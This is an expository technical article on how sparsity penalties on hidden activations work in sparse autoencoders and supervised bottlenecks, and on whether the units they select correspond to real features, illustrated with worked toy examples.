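# Sparsity penalties on hidden activations: do they recover real features or pick one simple solution among many?

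## Hidden activations, sparsity penalties and the question of recovery

A sparsity penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective that increases when the network's internal units are more active. Training with this penalty tends to leave only a few units active. Researchers in physics and in AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) often interpret these units as meaningful quantities, such as the order parameter that distinguishes one phase of matter from another, or a concept that a language model uses. It is an open question whether this interpretation is right, because quite different sets of units can often perform the same task equally well.

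The simplest network of this kind takes a list of numbers $x$ as input, computes a row of intermediate numbers from it, and computes its output from that row. The intermediate row is the hidden layer. Hidden unit $k$ multiplies the inputs by its own weights $w_k$, sums the results, adds a constant $b_k$ (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function $g$:

$$z_k = g(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

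The number $z_k$ is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of $g$ is the ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, turning the unit off, and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activations vary with the input, while weights and biases are fixed once training ends.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower a loss, averaged over the training data. With an L1 penalty on the activations, the loss for one input is

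$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The task error measures how badly the network performs its task, for instance how far its predictions are from the right answers. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and an input produces activations of 2, 0 and 0.5, the penalty adds 0.25 to the loss. Activity lowers the total loss only where it reduces the task error by more than it adds to the penalty.

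### Activations or weights

The same sum of absolute values can be taken over the weights instead of the activations. *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines both penalties, and their formulas differ only in the quantity summed. Yoshua Bengio's guide *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) nonetheless calls them mathematically very different. An L1 penalty on weights amounts to a prior, a belief held before seeing any data that most weights are near zero. An L1 penalty on activations can't be interpreted this way because its size depends on the training inputs. A unit that fires on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the activation penalty, however large its weights, but it adds as much to the weight penalty as a unit with equal weights that fires all the time.

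In the finished network, a removed weight is absent for every input, while the set of active units can change from one input to the next, a contrast that *ProSparse* (2024) draws for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For a set of simple Python-completion tasks, the smallest sub-network that could do them was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. They also kept only about one activation in four non-zero, so the two kinds of sparsity can be combined.

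In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried training language models to have sparse activations, so that they could interpret individual neurons directly. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron, and the text contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its predictions are better on average, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The calculation relies on the cross-entropy loss used to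 train language models, and they note that a squared-error loss need not have the same problem. They therefore trained a second network to decompose the activations of a language model trained without the sparsity constraint.

### Selecting units and coding sparsely

Sparsity penalties on activations have two main uses, and "sparse" means something different in each.

In a small supervised bottleneck, all the information needed for the task must pass through a handful of hidden units, or latents. The designer provides more latents than the task needs, and the penalty drives the surplus ones to zero for every input. If a remaining latent computes a measurable quantity, such as the average correlation between neighbouring spins in a magnet, that quantity is a descriptor, and the network has in effect selected it from the available candidates. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases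 of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of this sort for snapshots of quantum magnets.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has far more latents than input dimensions, but only a few are active for any given input. Researchers use SAEs because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, which works as long as few features are present at once. If so, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and the autoencoder is meant to find that set.

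Let $x$ now stand for a vector of $n$ activations taken from the model under study. The autoencoder has $m$ latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, its encoder, decoder and loss are

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j|$$

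The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ determine when each latent fires and how strongly. The vector $d_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the $m$ directions together are the dictionary. The bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset, subtracted from the input before encoding and added back in the reconstruction. The task error here is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction, so training needs no labels.

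Each $d_j$ has length one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, making every direction ten times longer and every activation ten times smaller would cut the penalty to a tenth. The autoencoder in that paper had no decoder bias and used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with its rows as the dictionary. Many later designs drop the penalty and limit the number of non-zero latents, L0, more directly. The TopK rule, for example, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

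In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 160, about 0.2% of the latents are active for any one input, but researchers hope that nearly all of them get used over a large body of text. A latent that never fires is therefore a defect in an autoencoder, whereas producing such latents is the aim in a supervised bottleneck. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for these dead latents during training and reset their encoder weights to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

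### Where the methods came from

Each use has a precursor from 1996. For selection, it is the lasso, a method for fitting linear models that Tibshirani (1996) proposed in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. The lasso minimises squared error while capping the sum of the absolute values of the regression coefficients, which is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty on them. Some coefficients come out exactly zero, so their predictors drop out of the model. In Tibshirani's example, which used data on men about to have prostate surgery, the lasso kept three of eight clinical measures. The lasso penalises weights rather than activations, but like a supervised bottleneck, it produces a short list of variables that applies to every case.

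The autoencoder developed from sparse coding. In the same year, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from the conjecture that a few descriptors out of a large set can represent any given natural image. They minimised reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how widely activity spreads over the coefficients. They tried three such measures, including the absolute value, with similar results. Trained on small patches of ten photographs of natural scenes, the method produced localised, oriented patterns much like those that drive simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. They also tested it on artificial images built from known components, and it found the components.

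Olshausen and Field ran a separate optimisation for each image to find its coefficients. A sparse autoencoder computes them in one pass through its encoder. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because they worried that a stronger one might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

The step to language models began with a toy problem in 2022, when the AI safety company Conjecture built artificial activations from known features. Its interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, describes how a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover those features. Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to small open language models in September 2023. A month later, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into as many as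 131,072 latents. By 2025, Google was releasing sparse autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

### Three meanings of "recovering a feature"

The claim that a sparse network has recovered a feature can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is sufficiency, meaning that the selected units carry enough information for the task. The evidence is accuracy for a classifier and usually explained variance for an autoencoder, which is the share of the variation in the input that the reconstruction captures. Cybiński and colleagues, for example, describe their network as selecting a small set of correlations "sufficient for a given learning task".

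Reproducibility means that retraining the network from a different random seed yields the same units, though possibly in a different order. Sufficiency doesn't guarantee reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found substantial disagreement between autoencoders that differed only in their seed. The two properties also respond differently to the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and only 29% did at 50 million.

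The strongest claim is that the units correspond to the variables that generated the data, or to those the model under study really uses. Cunningham and colleagues aim for a dictionary in which every true feature of the network has a close counterpart. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Correspondence is easiest to check on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In the more realistic synthetic setting used by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

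What the hidden units should correspond to depends on how the sparsity penalty is used. A supervised bottleneck is part of the network that makes the prediction, so that network trivially uses the bottleneck's active latents, but they may not correspond to anything in the outside world. A sparse autoencoder is trained on another network's activations, so the question is whether its latents correspond to features that the other network uses.

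A toy case shows how the claims come apart. Two thermometers, A and B, hang in a room and always show the same temperature $s$, a positive number. A cooling fan takes its signal from A alone and spins at speed $s$. A network with two hidden units, $z_1 = a \cdot A$ and $z_2 = b \cdot B$, has to predict the speed as $z_1 + z_2$. Its loss is

$$\big(s - (a+b)s\big)^2 + \lambda\,(|a| + |b|)\,s$$

As long as $a$ and $b$ are not negative, this depends only on their sum. Reading A alone, reading B alone and reading half of each are equally accurate and incur the same penalty, so sufficiency holds for all of them and the penalty does not favor any of them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step, so the gap between them stays at its random starting value. With a small $\lambda$, a run that starts at $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$ ends near 0.85 and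 0.15. A run with the starting values swapped ends up relying mostly on B, so reproducibility fails. Correspondence also fails for the run that relies on B, because warming that thermometer with a hand makes the network's prediction jump while the fan carries on as before.

Exact duplicates are rare in real data, but near-duplicates aren't. *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* lists highly correlated predictors among the situations in which the lasso can give unsatisfactory results. Runs can also agree on the wrong predictor. Suppose A drives the fan, but the log of A's readings contains a little random recording error and the log of B's does not. B is then the better predictor, so every run selects B, whatever its seed, even though A drives the fan.

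## How the penalty switches hidden units off

An L1 penalty can push a hidden unit's activation to exactly zero, while a penalty on squared activations only shrinks it.

### Soft thresholding

Let $a$ be the activation that would minimise the task error if there were no penalty, and suppose the error grows as half the squared distance from $a$. The loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-a)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

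For positive $z$, the slope of this loss is $z - a + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda$. That solution is positive only if $a$ is larger than $\lambda$. Negative values work the same way in mirror image. If $a$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the loss rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at $z = 0$. One formula covers every case:

$$z^* = \text{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\ 0)$$

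This rule is called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $a = 1.0$, the best activation is 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32. Leaving the activation at 1.0 would give a loss of 0.40, and switching it off would give 0.50. With $a = 0.3$, the best activation is zero, with a loss of 0.045, whereas keeping it at 0.3 would give 0.12. A squared penalty, $\lambda z^2/2$, would instead give an activation of $a/(1+\lambda)$, or about 0.71 for $a = 1.0$ and 0.21 for $a = 0.3$. Its slope approaches zero as $z$ does, so it shrinks nonzero activations without making them exactly zero.

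The stronger unit stays on, but its value falls by 0.4, the same amount that switched the weaker one off. This reduction is called shrinkage, and its size depends on how the error is written. Sparse autoencoders usually leave out the factor of one half, so the threshold and the reduction are both $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an autoencoder with a penalty strength of 1 reconstructs a single feature with a true value of 1 as ½.

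The ReLU encoder is a kind of soft threshold. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts with every latent at zero, takes one gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error, and applies soft thresholding without allowing negative values. The result is $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$, where $u$ measures how well the input matches the latent's direction. A ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda$ computes the same function. A trained autoencoder learns its encoder weights and biases instead of taking them from this formula.

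Shrinkage is easy to find in practice. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, reports on autoencoders trained on each of the six layers of the small language model Pythia-70M. In the first five layers, the reconstructions averaged only 84–89% of the length of the original activation vectors. Weak features lost the largest share of their strength, as the one-feature calculation predicts. The calculation also predicts that how often a feature fires makes no difference, but frequent features needed more correction than rare ones.

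The post's remedy was to freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder, along with a scaling factor for each latent, without the penalty. This cut the reconstruction error by 9% and undid 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions caused by substituting reconstructions for real activations. Retraining the encoder as well made the latents much less sparse. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that the penalty may also have led the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which rescaling can't repair.

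The cut-off matters more than the shrinkage in determining whether the surviving units are real features, because soft thresholding removes all weak activations, including those of real features.

### When a unit stays on

In a full network, $a$ isn't a fixed number, because the best value for one unit depends on what the others are doing. The same reasoning still works with gradients. For a unit that is not at zero, the slope of the loss is

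$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z_k} + \lambda\,\text{sign}(z_k)$$

A nonzero activation $z_k$ settles only where the two terms cancel, so the task gradient must equal $\lambda$ in size and have the opposite sign to $z_k$. In the example above, the task gradient at $z = 0.6$ is $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$, which balances the penalty. A unit at zero stays there if its task gradient is smaller than $\lambda$ in size, meaning that a small increase in its activation would reduce the task error by less than $\lambda$ per unit of activation.

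Cybiński and colleagues use an averaged version of this condition for TetrisCNN, their classifier for snapshots of quantum magnets. Each of its latents is the output of a branch, a small sub-network that processes one pattern of neighbouring spins. The same branch weights apply to every snapshot, so a branch survives if the average size of its task gradient over a batch of snapshots roughly matches its penalty strength. A branch can fail this test because it is irrelevant to the task or because another branch already supplies the same information.

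In a sparse autoencoder, a latent that is off for every input receives no gradient, because the ReLU is flat for negative totals. The latent can't recover, even if it would now be useful. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature starvation. A latent may therefore be dead because of an accident early in training.

### Why "off" is not exactly zero

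The formula gives exact zeros, but TetrisCNN's unused branches level off at small non-zero values. Cybiński and colleagues attribute this to the Adam optimiser, which they used in its AdamW variant.

Suppose a branch has become nearly useless, so that the penalty dominates its gradient. The gradient is then about $\lambda_k$ in size, and its sign is that of $z_k$. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate $\alpha$, which gives a step of $\alpha\lambda_k$. Adam also divides by the square root of $v$, a running average of recent squared gradients. Since those squares are all about $\lambda_k^2$, the step becomes

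$$\Delta z_k \approx -\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_k\,\text{sign}(z_k)}{\sqrt{v}} \approx -\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_k\,\text{sign}(z_k)}{\lambda_k} = -\alpha\,\text{sign}(z_k)$$

The penalty strength cancels out of the update. With a learning rate of 0.01, an activation of 0.004 keeps jumping between 0.004 and −0.006. Raising $\lambda_k$ from 0.4 to 400 doesn't change these jumps, although under plain gradient descent it would increase the step from 0.004 to 4. The penalty strength still determines whether a branch shrinks to this small oscillation, whose size depends on the learning rate.

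This derivation leaves out Adam's momentum and treats the activation as something the optimiser can change directly, whereas the optimiser actually changes the branch's weights. Cybiński and colleagues show that $\lambda_k$ still cancels when the optimiser changes the weights, but the floor then also depends on how strongly the activation responds to them. The learning rate therefore gives only the floor's order of magnitude, and two unused branches can have different floors.

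They tested the argument by training a classifier on snapshots of one of their two magnets, the XY system, with and without a falling learning rate. In one run, the learning rate started at 0.01 and halved whenever the validation score went five epochs (passes through the data) without improving. The unused branches fell with it, leaving a clear gap below the active ones. In the other run, the learning rate stayed at 0.01, the floor stayed near that value, and the unused branches overlapped with the weakest active ones. Three other schedules for lowering the learning rate also produced a clear gap, so the exact schedule seems to matter little.

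Whether a unit counts as active therefore depends on the final learning rate. Cybiński and colleagues count a branch as active if its activation ends up well above the floor. A fixed threshold can mislead. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, for example, a threshold of 0.01 would fall within the fluctuations. One can check by lowering the learning rate and continuing to train. An unused unit's activation should fall further, while an active unit's should stay about the same. Autoencoders with a ReLU avoid the problem because a negative input to the ReLU gives an output of exactly zero, so one can simply count the non-zero latents. TetrisCNN's branch outputs can be positive or negative, and no range of inputs sets them to exactly zero.

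### The rescaling loophole

In any network with an L1 penalty on its activations, rescaling the weights can lower the penalty without changing the predictions. Suppose the next layer multiplies an activation $z$ by a weight $v$. Halving the weights and bias that produce $z$, and doubling $v$, halves the unit's penalty and leaves every prediction the same. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without switching any unit off. Sparse autoencoders prevent this by fixing the length of their decoder directions.

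The task gradient of $z$ is proportional to $v$, so a unit whose task gradient is half of $\lambda$ meets the balance condition if $v$ doubles. Unless something limits $v$, any unit that is of some use can therefore stay active with almost no penalty.

In a sparse autoencoder, $v$ corresponds to the length of the latent's decoder direction. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe how, instead of fixing that length, one can multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Shrinking the activation and lengthening the direction to match then does not lower the penalty. When they made this change to an earlier design, they no longer had to reset dead latents during training.

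Fixing the length of the decoder's weight vectors works because no layers follow the decoder. A supervised bottleneck usually feeds several layers, and fixing the weight lengths in the first of them doesn't stop training from shrinking the activations. Training can halve all the bottleneck activations, halve the biases in the next layer and double the weights in the layer after that. If the units in between are ReLUs, halving their inputs and biases halves their outputs, so the predictions stay the same while the penalty falls by half. To prevent this, the constraint has to cover the later layers as well.

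Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, is the other common remedy, and its strength matters a great deal. Suppose the task needs $vz = 1$, and the loss contains the penalty $\lambda z$ plus a decay term $\mu v^2/2$. Substituting $z = 1/v$ gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{v} + \frac{\mu v^2}{2}, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } v = (\lambda/\mu)^{1/3}$$

If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 1, $v$ stays at 1 and the penalty has its full effect. If $\mu$ is 0.00001, $v$ grows to about 46 and $z$ shrinks to about 0.02. The total loss falls from about 1 to 0.03, so the loophole removes 97% of it. Decay on the weights that produce $z$ makes the problem worse because it also pushes those weights to shrink.

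TetrisCNN's weight decay is 0.00001. At the initial learning rate, this makes AdamW shrink each weight by one ten-millionth per step. Halving a weight this way would take about 7 million steps, far more than the 250-epoch limit allows, so the decay is too weak to close the loophole. Limited training time and a falling learning rate restrict how far the weights can drift, but they don't guarantee that branches end up on a common scale. Removing a unit and measuring the loss of accuracy is a safer way to judge how much it matters than looking at the size of its activation.

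### What the alternatives charge for

Other methods of enforcing sparsity differ mainly in what they penalize. The last column of the table shows whether a network could lower the penalty by halving all its activations and compensating in the next layer.

| Mechanism | What raises the cost | Does halving all activations help? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Total activation | Yes |
| L0 with learned thresholds | Number of active latents | No |
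| TopK | Nothing; the rule allows $k$ active latents | No |
| KL penalty towards a prior | Information about the input | No, because the prior sets the scale |
| Entropy term | Spreading activity over many units | No |
| Unequal L1 | Activation times the unit's own penalty strength | Yes |

The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues departs least from L1. One part of its encoder determines which latents are on, and another estimates how strongly they fire. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it doesn't lower the estimates of strength. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, this design needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstructions.

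An L0 penalty adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent. With the half-squared error from before, leaving $a$ unchanged gives a lower loss than setting it to zero only if $a^2/2$ exceeds $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.4$, the cut-off is about 0.89, so 1.0 stays at 1.0 and 0.3 becomes zero. Zhu and colleagues show that this rule is the JumpReLU, a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

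The number of active latents doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so the penalty has no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues instead learn a threshold for each latent, using inputs that fall very close to it. The threshold settles where keeping the latent on for these inputs reduces the reconstruction error by about $\lambda$ on average. This is the balance condition again, with the penalty now applied per latent. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the resulting reconstructions were as good as TopK's at the same L0, and often slightly better. The drawback, according to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), is that researchers can't set the L0 directly and have to search for a penalty strength that produces the one they want.

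TopK sets L0 directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations, so whether a latent stays on depends on the other latents. It can keep an activation of 0.3 on one input and zero an activation of 1.0 on another where $k$ others are larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that TopK autoencoders tend to overfit to the $k$ used in training. It also describes training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK only afterwards. This was sometimes more efficient than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger L1 penalty, which would make sense if the stronger penalty also shrinks the activations more.

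TopK has no shrinkage term, but it can leave many latents dead. When Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, 80–88% of the latents were dead. They left out the auxiliary loss that most researchers add to revive dead latents, so these figures describe only the bare TopK rule.

KL penalties belong to variational autoencoders, whose latents are deliberately noisy. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the network draws the latent's value at random from that distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a fixed prior. For a standard normal prior, it is

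$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

The KL cost is zero when $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ for every input, so the latent carries only noise. An unused latent therefore has a cost near zero, but its sampled values still vary. Shrinking the signal and the noise together doesn't avoid the cost. For example, halving both from $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ raises it from 0.82 to 1.04.

Entropy terms penalize activity that is spread evenly across units, which L1 ignores. Two units with average activations of 0.5 and 0.5 incur the same L1 penalty as two with 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of their shares of the total, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is 0.69 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, and it falls to zero when only one unit is active. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, add such a term to train Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight.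 They found that an L1 penalty on the average size of the curves' outputs was not enough by itself to make the networks sparse. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, use two entropy terms, one that favours outputs with few inputs and another that favours inputs feeding few outputs.

Penalties can also differ from unit to unit. Chaudhry and colleagues propose adjusting each latent's penalty during training, from as little as 1% of the base rate for latents with high average activity to as much as ten times that rate for weak ones. They also add a small squared penalty for stability. The aim is to spare strong latents from shrinkage, which they had measured at up to about 25% with ordinary L1 on Pythia-70M. At an L0 of about 32 on that model, only 1.3% of latents were dead, against 13.9% for TopK without its auxiliary loss. But explained variance fell from 0.76 to 0.72, and on Llama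 3.1 8B it fell from 0.51 to 0.20.

TetrisCNN's designers set the penalty strengths in advance to favour simple descriptors. The strength is 0.001 for a branch that looks at single spins, 0.1 for pairs, 10 for patterns of three and 1,000 for patterns of four. By the balance condition, a three-spin branch needs a task gradient 100 times larger than a two-spin branch does to survive. The differences are this steep because larger branches can also compute what the smaller ones inside them compute, so equal penalties would do little to favour the small ones. Cybiński and colleagues note that the penalty could instead grow with the distance that a pattern spans, or be higher for branches that ignore the lattice's symmetry. Each choice defines "simple" differently and could leave a different set of surviving branches for the same snapshots.

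## Why many hidden codes fit the same data, and which ties a penalty breaks

The task error depends on a hidden code only through the layers that come after it. If the code changes and those layers change to compensate, the predictions and the error stay the same. An activation penalty can separate two such codes only if their total activations differ, and the code with the lower total isn't always the one that matches the real variables.

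### Changes that leave the output intact

Hidden units have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their weights, never changes the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the other changes that leave the output the same in common designs. ReLU units allow rescaling, which creates the loophole described above. Tanh units allow a sign flip, because reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and its outgoing weights cancels out.

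Layers with no nonlinearity between them allow far more. If the next layer multiplies the code $z$ by a matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $M$

$$W z = (W M^{-1})(M z)$$

The code $Mz$ therefore works as well as $z$, even if $M$ mixes every unit with every other.

A ReLU layer usually can't output a rotated version of its code, because a rotation produces negative values, but a bottleneck with a more flexible encoder can. If the layers after the bottleneck are flexible too, the change doesn't have to be linear. For example, the code $(s_1, s_2)$ can become $(s_1,\ s_2 + s_1^3)$, as long as the later layers subtract the cube of the first number from the second.

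Networks with spare units have still more freedom, because one can add units that the next layer ignores, add groups of units whose effects cancel, or split one unit into copies. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that a broad class of such changes consists of adding, duplicating and scaling features. They compare hidden codes using a similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the codes for every pair of inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. For ten inputs in general position, 44 ReLU units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the similarity matrix's correlation with almost any chosen matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

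An L1 penalty removes some of this freedom. The table assumes that every unit has the same penalty strength.

| Change to the code | What it requires | Effect on the L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Nothing special | None |
| Flipping a unit's sign | Tanh or linear units | None |
| Shrinking activations | ReLU or linear units, and free weights in the next layer | Falls |
| Adding units that cancel or have no effect | Spare units | Rises |
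| Sharing one activation between copies | Spare ReLU or linear units | None |
| Rotating the code | An encoder that can produce the rotated code | Depends on the data |
| Bending the code nonlinearly | Flexible layers on both sides | Depends on the map and the data |

Theiss and colleagues study a different rule, which selects the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among all those that compute the same function. Under certain conditions, this gives a single similarity matrix, however many spare units there are. But the individual units can still differ. If a ReLU unit has an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $a$, and the function fixes their product at a positive value $c$, the smallest possible value of $w^2 + a^2$ is $2c$. If two copies contribute $c/2$ each, the minimum for each copy is $c$, so the total is again $2c$ and the similarity matrix is unchanged.

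Robustness to noise could also select among hidden codes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with quite different hidden codes. Far fewer codes are possible when the network must tolerate noise in its weights, and those codes are specific to the task.

### Which axes have the lowest L1 cost

Whether L1 can settle a rotation depends on how the real variables behave. Suppose two sources, $s_1$ and $s_2$, generate the data, and the bottleneck has two units that can take either sign. One possible code is $(s_1, s_2)$ itself. Another is the same code rotated by 45 degrees:

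$$z_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The next layer can rotate the code back without lengthening its weight vectors, so the rescaling loophole plays no part in the comparison.

If only one source is active at a time, a typical input is $(1, 0)$. The true code has an L1 norm of 1 and the rotated code, $(0.71, -0.71)$, has an L1 norm of 1.41, so an L1 penalty favours the true axes.

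If both sources are always either +1 or −1, the true code has an L1 penalty of 2. The rotated code has one unit at 1.41 or −1.41 and the other at zero, so its penalty is 1.41. L1 now favours the wrong axes, and each unit encodes a sum or difference of the sources.

If the two sources are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them gives two independent Gaussians with the same variance. At a variance of 1, the average L1 penalty is about 1.60 for every rotation, so L1 doesn't favor any of them.

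The first two results follow from geometry. When all the dictionary directions have length one, any code that reconstructs an input exactly has an L1 norm at least as large as the input's length. The two are equal only if a single dictionary direction points along the input or directly opposite to it. The L1 penalty therefore favours directions along which many data points lie. If the sources usually act alone, these are the sources' directions.

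The penalty can favor the true code even when the sources are sometimes active together. Suppose each source is independently active with probability $p$, with a value of +1 or −1 when active. The average penalty is then $2p$ for the true code and $\sqrt{2}\,p\,(2-p)$ for the code rotated by 45 degrees. The true code has the lower penalty when $p$ is below $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. At $p = 0.1$ the penalties are 0.20 for the true code and 0.27 for the rotated one, while at $p = 0.8$ they are 1.60 and 1.36.

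Independence matters as much as rarity. If two features each appear in one input in a thousand, but always together, the input is $(1, 1)$ whenever they appear. The penalty is then 1.41 if one latent represents the pair and 2 if each feature has its own latent. Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general one's role, arises because it reduces the penalty in a similar way.

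### Ties between interchangeable descriptors

L1 can't break the tie between the two thermometers in the first section, so the split depends on the random starting weights. Let $t$ be the share of the signal that a network takes from thermometer A, and $1 - t$ the share from B. The L1 penalty is proportional to $|t| + |1 - t|$, which is 1 for every $t$ between 0 and 1. At $t = 1.2$ the sum is 1.4, so L1 rules out solutions in which one unit overshoots and the other cancels the excess.

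Other penalties can narrow the choice. A squared penalty, $t^2 + (1-t)^2$, is lowest at an even split. An L0 penalty counts one active unit when $t$ is 0 or 1 and two anywhere in between, so it favors a single thermometer but doesn't determine which one.

Unequal L1 penalties do determine which unit is used. With strengths $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the total penalty is proportional to $\lambda_A t + \lambda_B (1-t)$, which is lowest when the unit with the smaller $\lambda$ carries all the activation. This is how TetrisCNN's steeply rising penalties favour a two-spin branch over a three-spin branch that computes the same thing. The designers' ranking breaks the tie, and nothing in the data supports one choice over the other.

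Noise can also break a tie, though often in favour of a mixture. If the two thermometers have independent reading errors with variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, the task error is lowest at

$$t = \frac{v_B}{v_A + v_B}$$

If thermometer A's error has a variance of 1 and the other's has a variance of 4, the best share for A is 0.8 rather than 1, because averaging the two readings cancels some of the error. A penalty that forced the network to choose one thermometer would make its predictions slightly worse.

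In a finite dataset, chance also affects which thermometer is selected. Suppose A and B differ by only 0.1 on a typical reading, and the quantity to predict contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ examples, the standard error of the fitted share is about $1/(0.1\sqrt{n})$. For 100 examples this is 1, as wide as the entire range of tied shares, so two researchers with different samples could select different thermometers without either making a mistake. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 10,000 examples.

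### The Rashomon effect

The same problem arises with whole models. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give very different accounts of one event. His simplest example is choosing five predictors out of 30 for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. In the three equations he wrote out to illustrate this, only one of the 14 variables appears more than once.

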